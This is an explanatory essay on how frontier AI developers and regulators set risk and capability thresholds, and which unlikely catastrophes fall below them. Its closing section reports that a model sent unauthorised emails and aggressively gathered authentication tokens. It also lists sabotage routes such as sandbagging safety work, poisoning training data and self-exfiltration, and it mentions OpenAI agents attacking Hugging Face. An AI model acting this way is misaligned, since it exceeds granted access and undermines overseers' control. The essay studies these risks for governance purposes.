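# Should frontier AI risk thresholds account for catastrophes judged too unlikely to act on?

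## What does a risk threshold limit?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They write text and software, and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same abilities could help a criminal group break into a power company's network or help a novice make a biological weapon, and a model might pursue aims its developer never intended. Developers and regulators have therefore begun to set thresholds in advance. If a model crosses one, the developer must add safeguards or stop.

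A threshold can govern whether a company starts or continues a training run, lets its own staff and software use the finished model, or releases the model outside the company. Release can mean giving access to a few vetted customers, offering the model to the public through servers the developer controls, or publishing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), which cannot be undone. Outsiders know least about internal use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that rules for that step may be largely absent.

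At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies for managing severe risks. These policies are usually called safety frameworks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with safety frameworks in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

Safety engineers use "risk" to mean the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A tail event is unlikely but extremely severe; a common example is a pandemic that someone starts with a model's help. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Release decisions should depend on residual risk because the public uses the model with its safeguards on, unless someone removes them.

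A model's risk also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a new model would create a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a catastrophic cyberattack. This is its absolute risk, the whole risk it poses regardless of what other developers do. If a rival already sells an equally able model, attackers gain little from the new one, so its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a stated baseline, may be close to zero. Both figures can be correct, but marginal risk changes with the baseline. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers variously use human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparison with earlier AI systems can gradually make intolerable risks look normal, since each release raises the baseline for the next.

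### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold limits the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a rule that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes as a proxy. Compute is easy to measure and outsiders can check it, but it is a rough guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum is the developers' own industry body, and its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats compute as a first filter at best, because better algorithms can give small models dangerous abilities and some very large models have only benign ones.

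A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on the likelihood and severity of harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards, for example the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rules based on capability thresholds as if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the developer must respond in a way it chose beforehand.

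Developers mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk, and the main reason is practical. They can test for it before release, and a government institute can repeat the test. A risk estimate needs a good deal more. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one route of misuse as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm of a success. A capability test bears mainly on P. In trials that they cite, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six attempts out of ten, and no model from before 2026 had completed it at all. This is good evidence of ability. It leaves open how many criminals would try, how far real networks resemble the simulated one, and how much damage each break-in would do.

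P can rise faster than a tester might expect, because an attack succeeds only if every stage does. If an attack has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. At 80% per stage, it succeeds about 33% of the time, so a modest improvement at each stage can increase the risk tenfold.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, so a capability test cannot show how much absolute risk a system poses or whether its safeguards are proportionate. The industry does not really dispute this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) says that risk thresholds have the advantage of measuring risk directly, but are difficult to implement reliably because future risks are complex and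 uncertain.

### The general form

In its simplest form a risk threshold is an inequality:

P(H ≥ S during T) ≤ p

A risk threshold sets a maximum, p, on the probability that an activity causes harm H of at least severity S during a period T. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) gives the template of less than an X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year. It also describes this as probability times severity, which is strictly a different quantity, because in a product a low probability can offset a high severity. The template instead fixes the severity and limits the probability of reaching it.

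A risk threshold p is meaningful only if it specifies the period, activity and harm it covers. Ziosi and colleagues cite two examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. The aviation figure is much smaller partly because it covers an hour rather than a year. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year could carry an annual risk of about three in a million within that limit. The two figures also measure different harms, the loss of safe flight and death. For AI, p might apply to one request, one model, one company or a whole year of everybody's use.

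The activity matters just as much, including how a model is released and who uses it. Anterola and colleagues multiply a model's expected harm by a factor for the manner of release: 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for published weights, which users can copy and modify. On their central assumptions, a model at the level of Mythos Preview would stay under a benchmark of $1 billion of added harm a year only if its effective exposure fell to about 1.5% of public access. They chose those assumptions themselves, for illustration, so the 1.5% deserves little weight, but expected harm depends on release conditions whatever the exact figure. Many company thresholds also don't specify the user, although a model that can't help a novice enough to complete an attack may still be very useful to an expert.

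Estimates of the harm can differ enormously depending on whether they count reported or total losses. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI came to $16.6 billion in 2024, while Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for the worldwide cost, including spending on defence. S could also refer to either one event or a year's total. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A thousand attacks in a year that cost $2 million each would total $2 billion without any of them reaching that threshold. The law also gives no number for the probability, so p is left to judgement.

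Even a complete threshold of this form limits only the chance of reaching S, not how far the harm could exceed it. If S is 50 deaths, two models with the same chance of reaching S get the same result, even if the worst plausible accident would kill 60 people with one model and a million with the other.

### Two risks with the same expected harm

Suppose that each year, using a model carries a 10% chance of an accident that kills one person and a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that kills 100,000. Expected harm is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its harm, summed over all outcomes. The accident contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 expected deaths a year, and the catastrophe contributes the same amount (0.000001 × 100,000 = 0.1).

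If the developer disregards anything less likely than one in 10,000 a year, it will still consider the accident, which is a thousand times more likely than that, but ignore the catastrophe, which is a hundred times less likely. It will therefore leave out half of the expected deaths. Because the cut-off depends only on probability, the developer would still ignore the same one-in-a-million event if it would kill 100 million people, even though it would then contribute 100 expected deaths a year, a thousand times as many as the accident.

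The problem comes from using a cut-off on probability alone. A developer could apply the general form several times, with a smaller p for each larger S. The catastrophe's probability would then exceed a limit of one in 10 million a year on events that kill at least 100,000 people. The developer could instead limit expected harm. Both options require someone to decide what chance of mass death is acceptable.

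Equal expected harm does not prove that the two risks deserve equal treatment. The accident would happen about ten times in a century, so a regulator could check the 10% estimate against experience. The catastrophe has only about a one in 10,000 chance of happening in that time, and a century without one would be almost as likely if its true probability were ten times higher. That could be a reason to be cautious about the estimate, or a reason not to base decisions on such a poorly supported number.

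### The 2024 proposal

The debate about risk thresholds for frontier AI starts with a 2024 proposal by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung. Drawing on other industries, they proposed that a company should define risk thresholds, use them to set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions such as whether to begin a large training run or release a model. They observed that a few such decisions could create much of the risk, and that companies did not seem to use risk thresholds when making them. Companies that had said which systems were too dangerous to release had defined those systems by their capabilities.

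For example, a company might decide to accept at most a one-in-10,000 chance a year that its model contributes to a cyberattack causing $1 billion in damage. Its analysts model how such an attack could happen and conclude that giving the public access to a model that can complete the whole attack unaided would exceed that limit. The company sets its capability threshold at that ability, or somewhat below it for safety. It then tests each new model against the threshold, so it doesn't have to estimate the probability of catastrophe again before each launch.

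They argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because the public cares about harm and a capability threshold needs some reason for being set where it is. But they also argue that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably enough to base decisions on the estimates alone. Their compromise is for the company to use risk estimates when it sets capability thresholds, then use capability tests to judge whether a model has reached them. Ziosi and colleagues also argue that without a reason for where a capability threshold is set, safeguards are hard to justify or calibrate, because nothing ties them to a concrete harm.

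Other experts share the worry about estimates. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Participants generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, and that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that when specialists from aviation and nuclear power met AI developers at the AI Action Summit, participants pointed out that frontier models are new, general-purpose and constantly changing, and have few past accidents to learn from. Some replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

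That answer is fair as far as novelty goes, but the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 could break a reactor accident into smaller failures and put a probability on each. This works when the ways to fail are more or less known in advance, and Jackson and colleagues doubt that they are for a general-purpose model in an open-ended setting. Participants at the summit also pointed out that a threshold expresses a judgement about how safe is safe enough, and that a precise probability can hide this judgement however good the data are.

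By 2026 companies had mostly adopted the last part of the proposal, deciding by capability thresholds, without the first part. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues found that companies had set these thresholds in an ad hoc manner with limited justification, and in September Jackson and colleagues still called them "largely qualitative and/or capability-based". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0% for a fully quantitative risk tolerance. OpenAI's framework describes severe harm as thousands of people dead or injured or hundreds of billions of dollars lost, but it assigns no probability to any particular risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies also tend to accept risks one domain at a time and often don't say how those risks combine.

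Anterola and colleagues made the only serious attempt from outside the companies at the middle step, deriving capability thresholds from expected harm. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number. They did produce a number for cyberattacks, with heavy caveats, and proposed that enhanced safeguards begin once a model's rate of completing the simulated 32-step attack is distinguishable from zero. They say this trigger would still hold if the harm figures changed, because it is justified by the jump in ability. So even for cyberattacks, the more tractable domain, the risk estimate shows why the threshold matters but doesn't determine where it is set.

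Setting capability thresholds therefore means accepting some probability of catastrophe, usually without writing it down. A model that stays under these thresholds can still pose a below-threshold risk, which is a possible catastrophe whose estimated likelihood is too low to trigger action under the framework in use. Should such a catastrophe count in the decision to train, use or release the model, and if so, how?

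## How do current frameworks set thresholds, and which risks fall below them?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all publish safety frameworks. The frameworks differ on which abilities matter, who makes the decision and how firmly the company commits itself, but none specifies what probability of a given level of harm the company would accept. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve developers' frameworks for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found the same omission in all of them. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and still gives no such figure.

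The current frameworks were last updated at different times between April 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised a revision in August 2026, but it announced no new edition among its safety news between early October and 9 November, so the 2025 text is probably still in force. Google DeepMind (2025) updated its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 and added a new kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in some domains in April 2026. xAI published its final framework in August 2025.

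| Developer | What triggers action | Who decides | Harm in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four levels of ability: making known chemical or biological weapons, making new ones, sabotage by a misaligned system, automated research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The most severe harms, such as existential threats |
| OpenAI | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost |
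| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels for weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Little published detail | "Severe harm", left undefined in 2025 |
| xAI | Risks that it considers "material and unjustifiable" | Little published detail | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage |

xAI comes closest to a numerical line. As SaferAI reports, the company wants to prevent more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. In the general form of a risk threshold this supplies S, the severity, and leaves out p. It also covers only misuse and doesn't extend to a model that escapes its developer's control. If the line is in danger, xAI "may" shut the system down for a time. An earlier draft had contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed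 from the final version. Its model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack.

Google DeepMind says it explicitly determines whether a risk is acceptable. But SaferAI found that DeepMind tied its Critical Capability Levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm." DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, because it considered its capability levels for that risk exploratory.

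OpenAI ties its levels to specific responses. A model has High biological ability if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year keeps the baseline from rising with each release. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Safeguards must then meet the same standard during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones.

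Anthropic's thresholds bind the company less than they used to. The third version of its policy, which took effect in February 2026, pairs each capability level with Anthropic's own plan and a stricter recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research but can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every rival with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

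The recommendations use imprecise terms such as "significantly". For known weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Suppose that a small group has a one-in-a-million chance each year of starting a pandemic without the model and a two-in-a-million chance with it. The model doubles the probability, but the absolute increase is only one in a million. If the pandemic would kill 10 million people, that increase adds 10 expected deaths a year for that one group. Careful readers could disagree about whether the model makes the group "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm.

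### The legal lines

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the obligations behind it are law, and most of the large developers have signed it. Measure 4.1, on acceptance criteria, requires signatories to describe and justify how they will decide whether the systemic risks from a model are acceptable, both individually and overall. For the four categories the code names (cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), they must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. They may also add risk estimates to these tiers.

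European regulators ask companies to set capability thresholds and justify them, which a company can do without estimating any probabilities. Measure 4.1 of the code also requires a safety margin that allows for tests that underestimate the model's capabilities, improvements made after testing, and users getting around safeguards. This margin is the part of the code most relevant to unlikely catastrophes because it covers some of what the assessment missed, but the company chooses how wide to make it.

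In May 2026, OpenAI responded with a separate document for its European and Californian duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* closely follows the European scheme, with a section on deciding whether risk is acceptable and tiers for each of the four categories.

California's Senate Bill 53 sets limits of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage, but it covers only a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to such an incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York's RAISE Act, which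 takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figures.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" differently, to mean the gravest harms that advanced AI might do, such as threats to humanity's survival or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It handles statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. Anthropic's sense is broader than California's definition in one respect, since a collapse of the balance of power between states could qualify without being tied to a single incident or a number of deaths. It is much narrower in another, since a chemical attack that killed 60 people would meet California's definition but fall far short of destabilising the world.

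OpenAI's threshold is also far higher than those in the statutes. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion would be twenty times the Californian figure but would still fall short of the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI counts as severe harm. OpenAI says that its other safety work covers many lesser harms, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get proportionate attention. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it means that "below the threshold" can describe very different events depending on whose threshold is used.

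Under these frameworks, developers may set aside a possible catastrophe because they don't track its category, judge the model's ability too low, consider the pathway to harm implausible, or accept the risk that remains after safeguards.

### Categories outside the framework

OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if it meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, meaning there is an identifiable causal path to severe harm, and measurable, meaning OpenAI can test for the abilities involved. The harm must meet OpenAI's definition of severe. It must also be net new, meaning existing tools, such as those of 2021, do not already make it possible. Finally, the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy once it happens.

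OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, treated persuasion, the use of models to change people's beliefs, as one of four main risks, with its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the April 2025 version, saying that it didn't meet the framework's criteria and that many of its problems need solutions at the level of society. The company continued to forbid the use of its products for political manipulation and to investigate misuse. In May 2026, it included the subject again, now called harmful manipulation, in the document it wrote for regulators.

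In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, published in Future of Being Human, Andrew Maynard, who studies how institutions deal with risk, compares the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He finds that a risk is more likely to stay in a company's own framework if it is measurable, severe and auditable, and if addressing it does little to hurt the company's competitive position. He calls the risks that drop out "orphan risks". He sees little evidence that the danger from persuasion rose much between the two documents, but he thinks California and the EU had begun to influence the list in the meantime.

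The sequence of events supports him, though one could defend OpenAI's original choice. Most harm from persuasion is diffuse, and a framework that tried to cover every serious social problem would be of little use for stopping a pandemic. But the criteria apply to whole categories, and a category whose typical harms are mild or slow can still contain a tail event, such as a manipulated crisis between nuclear powers. Excluding the category excludes that event too. Maynard's complaint about what replaced the old category also seems fair. OpenAI did work on persuasion internally, but it published no threshold and committed to no response in advance.

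The requirement that a risk be measurable has a similar effect on nuclear weapons. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics in 2025. It explained that building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge and scarce material, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. Only the first reason bears on how likely the harm is, because being hard to study doesn't make a danger less likely. Cohere, a Canadian developer, gave a reason of the second kind for excluding nuclear, radiological and self-replication risks altogether. According to SaferAI, the company argued that studies of their likelihood were immature and often didn't clearly explain how the harm would happen.

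Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. None of its four levels of ability concerns hacking, and the changelog shows that none has been added since version 3.0. Yet Anthropic's own Mythos Preview completed the simulated 32-step network attack. The company addresses hacking in its usage policy and compliance documents, but an increase in hacking ability, however large, doesn't by itself cross any threshold in the policy that Anthropic describes as its framework for managing catastrophic risk.

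Some risks also have no category yet. SaferAI rated twelve companies on whether they have a process for discovering new kinds of risk, such as letting testers explore a model without a fixed list of dangers. All twelve scored between 0% and 10%.

### Models judged to be below the trigger

Developers act on a tracked category only if they conclude that a model has reached the relevant level, and that conclusion can be uncertain. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If it had decided that the model could, the policy then in force would have required it to describe the main ways the model might pursue its own aims and explain how it had addressed them. Anthropic concluded that the model could not, but added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult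 and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

A finding of "not crossed" treats an uncertain judgement as definite. Suppose a company is 90% sure its model lacks a dangerous ability, and a model with that ability would bring a 1% chance of catastrophe a year without stronger safeguards. The 10% chance that the company is wrong then creates a risk of 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000 a year. Many people would call that high for a catastrophe, but the framework requires nothing because the model was judged to be below the threshold. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The threshold did not require that report, but it was a sensible response to a near miss.

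OpenAI handled a similar doubt differently six months later. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI treated this uncertainty as a reason to act. It said on 18 August that it had applied its strictest security to work involving Astra and extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until they met the new standard, while some training and evaluation that already met it continued. By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to say in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

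The two cases aren't a clean comparison, because they involved different abilities and because an attack by some of OpenAI's own agents on the AI company Hugging Face had also alarmed OpenAI that summer. They still show how much the burden of proof matters. A modest probability of danger is enough to trigger safeguards if a developer must act unless it can rule a level out, but not if it acts only once it believes the model has reached that level. OpenAI's framework leans towards the second rule for routine cases. When a model's automated test results stay below a set mark, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks High or Critical ability and recommend no further action, even though OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

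Developers can also revise their thresholds, as Anthropic did for automated research in July 2026. One way to cross that threshold is for AI progress to reach twice the rate the company would otherwise expect. Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools have made research dramatically faster than it would be without them but overall progress is steady or slowing, for example because other sources of progress have run out. It reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress suggests this hasn't begun. The argument has some force, but under this rule a company could depend on AI for most of its research, with all the openings for sabotage that this creates, and remain below this threshold. The separate threshold for misaligned systems would have to cover that risk.

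### Pathways set aside

Within a tracked category, developers plan for some routes to disaster and leave out others. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard that then applied to its more dangerous models. The standard no longer required the company to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who decides to steal them. It had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working under pressure from a state, and the change excluded all other insiders under such pressure.

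Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The biological scenarios that worried it involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. Because few employees could steal the model, Anthropic judged that insider theft did not significantly affect the level of risk.

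This argument is reasonable as a comparison of relative size. If jailbreaks account for nearly all the danger, money spent on watching employees would do more good elsewhere. But a pathway can be small beside another and still matter. If jailbreaks carried a one-in-100 chance of catastrophe a year and insiders one in 10,000, insiders would contribute about 1% of the total. Once the company had fixed the jailbreaks, insiders would account for most of the remaining risk. Anthropic's current policy covers insiders again at the level of automated research, where its recommendation includes malicious employees "with maximal levels of access", including the chief executive.

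Lawmakers often write this kind of exclusion into the definition of risk. California's statute covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk, and the EU AI Act defines systemic risk partly by "reasonably foreseeable" effects. METR (2025) adopted similar wording in a sample framework for companies, which defines systemic risks as those that "could reasonably foreseeably" cause large-scale harm. METR based an earlier edition mainly on a draft of the European code and did not present it as an ideal.

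How much this wording excludes depends on what "foreseeable" means. It may mean that a careful person could have thought of the event. A pandemic started with a model's help is then plainly foreseeable, however unlikely, since several developers already test for it. It may instead mean that a careful person would have thought the event likely enough to prepare for. That reading excludes a one-in-a-million catastrophe, however many people it would kill. The word "material" in the Californian definition seems to support the second reading, although a lawyer could argue that even a tiny chance of a million deaths is material.

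A test of imminence excludes more risks. Developers in California must warn an authority within 24 hours if a safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Imminence makes sense as a trigger for warnings, but it would work badly as a condition for restricting a model, because a steady 1% chance of catastrophe per decade is never imminent. OpenAI's criterion that harm be "instantaneous or irremediable" concerns how fast the harm unfolds once it begins, not how soon it begins. An event can be very unlikely, or many years away, and still satisfy it.

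### Risk accepted after safeguards

Safeguards reduce a risk without removing it, so releasing a dangerous model always means accepting some risk. OpenAI has the most explicit procedure for deciding whether to accept it. Staff write a report listing the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, taking into account what other companies have already released, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

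Astra is the clearest example. It met the Critical threshold, and OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards, accepting whatever chance of catastrophe remained. An outsider can't tell from the phrase "sufficiently minimize" how large that chance is allowed to be. Suppose that a model without safeguards would bring a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, and that safeguards stop 99% of such attacks. The remaining risk is one in 100,000 a year, or an average of 10 deaths a year. OpenAI's wording doesn't settle whether this is sufficient because the risk fell a hundredfold, or insufficient because 10 expected deaths a year is a lot for a single product.

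Anthropic acknowledges the same difficulty. It expects to continuously meet its own recommended standard for known biological and chemical weapons, but says it can't guarantee this when attackers keep adapting. Both companies also allow themselves to weigh a model's risk against what competitors are doing. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that lowering them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and they remain stronger than the rival's.

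Someone must at least consider a residual risk before accepting it, but a risk in an untracked category never reaches the Safety Advisory Group, and nobody has to write down how large it might be.

### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed attempt to judge these documents. The researchers drew 65 weighted criteria from the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, as adapted for AI in SaferAI's own earlier proposal. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses, and treats risks, and how it governs that process. One researcher scored governance and another scored most of the criteria, all on a scale from 0% to 100%, and two more reviewed the results for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

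Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On setting a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company is willing to take, Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. Meta did well by describing specific outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. Several companies described the harm they feared in reasonable detail but did not say how much chance of it they would tolerate. Hardly any had sought outside advice on that question or explained how they would answer it.

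The researchers also checked whether each company had explained why its safeguards at each threshold would keep the remaining risk within its stated tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 50% because it gave reasons for matching particular security levels to particular abilities. OpenAI and Meta scored 25%, and half of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. None showed in advance that its thresholds were in the right place, which a company can't do without first stating how much risk it will accept.

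The low marks need careful interpretation because they measure what companies committed to on paper, so a careful company that writes little would score below a careless one that writes well. Companies also get credit for having a process, regardless of its quality. SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it scored, that of the Emirati company G42, and it marked every company against its own standard, which it describes as aspirational. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, and we can infer little from it about the rewritten version. The comparison between companies is more robust than the absolute figures. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall can't be blamed on immature science. On risk analysis, however, that company would have scored only 39%, its lowest result in the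 four areas.

### Why developers avoid numbers

Developers leave probabilities out because they don't trust the estimates. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point on behalf of the industry, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for a sixfold safety buffer, so that tests would give warning well before further scaling brought a model to a dangerous level. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It then replaced the figure in the policy with a requirement for informal estimates. A numerical requirement that nobody can measure can easily go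 unmet without anyone noticing, and a probability of catastrophe would be far harder to measure than a scaling buffer.

But if a company can't tell whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000 or one in a million, it lacks grounds for treating the risk as negligible, just as it lacks grounds for halting a model. If its framework requires no action until the evidence is good, the company is in effect assuming the lower figure.

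The objection also applies more to estimates than to tolerances. A company could declare, without forecasting anything, that it will not knowingly run more than a one-in-100,000 chance a year of causing a million deaths, because this only states how much risk it is willing to impose on other people. Sceptics can reply that such a promise means little if nobody can check whether the company has kept it, and that a precise figure would make guesswork look authoritative. They have a point, although "sufficiently minimize" is no easier to check.

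Companies may also avoid stating probabilities for legal reasons, because a specific figure would give a regulator something definite to enforce. SaferAI's researchers observe that detailed commitments can create legal liability, and California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation of its own framework.

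## How are accepted risks tracked, reported and justified?

Outsiders can judge a developer's decision to accept a residual risk only from what the developer publishes. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports, which rate the residual risk in words such as "very low". OpenAI's 2025 framework ties its reporting to each model release. European and American laws add further duties but leave developers considerable discretion over which risks to report.

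### What Anthropic must report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover every model the public can use, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model.

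Each report is organised around threat models, which are specific ways that an AI model might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic must explain how it chose them and include at least the dangers for which its policy sets thresholds. For each one, it must present evidence of its models' capabilities and behaviour, describe the safeguards, and analyse the absolute risk that remains. It must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits to the world justify it. Anthropic also promises to disclose when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if the model seems to add little to the risk from rivals' models.

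The duty to analyse remaining risk applies whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, so a possible catastrophe that is too unlikely to trigger any safeguard should still appear in the report if it falls under a chosen threat model. This improves on a framework that records only crossings, but it makes the choice of threat models very important. Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) concentrated on a few prominent catastrophic risks. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to state a probability or define the words it uses as ratings.

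Anthropic must report noteworthy cases in which its safeguards changed or lapsed. It must also reconsider the decisions it made between reports to use risky models internally, and say whether they still look reasonable given new information. Because Anthropic redoes the analysis for each report, a judgement that some risk is low should last six months at most.

Staff experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, usually receive it afterwards. They must approve it only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk.

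External review is mandatory only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has redacted so much of the report that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review. The reviewer sees an almost unredacted report, publishes any disagreements, and says whether the redactions bear on them. Inside the company, at least 200 employees must receive the full report. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received it.

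### The misalignment rating

Anthropic began with a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which considered whether models the company had deployed by summer 2025 might act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. The report put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". An internal team and METR both reviewed the work. According to the full report (Anthropic, 2025), the company gave both reviewers all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

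The rating barely changed in February 2026, when Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* gives the rating as "very low but not negligible". On rare occasions the model had sent unauthorised emails to finish a task, and in internal trials it had aggressively collected authentication tokens, which give access to other systems. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the model trying too hard to complete its tasks.

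The report considered eight routes to catastrophe, listed in METR (2026). A model could hold back effort on safety research or sabotage a particular project. It could help a future misaligned model by hiding flaws in code or poisoning training data. It could copy itself out of the company or run secretly inside it, and it could undermine the work of other AI developers or the decisions of governments. Anthropic looked for factors that made each route less likely. It also made a more general argument based on its experience with earlier models, its tests of the new model's behaviour, and the model's limited ability to undermine those tests.

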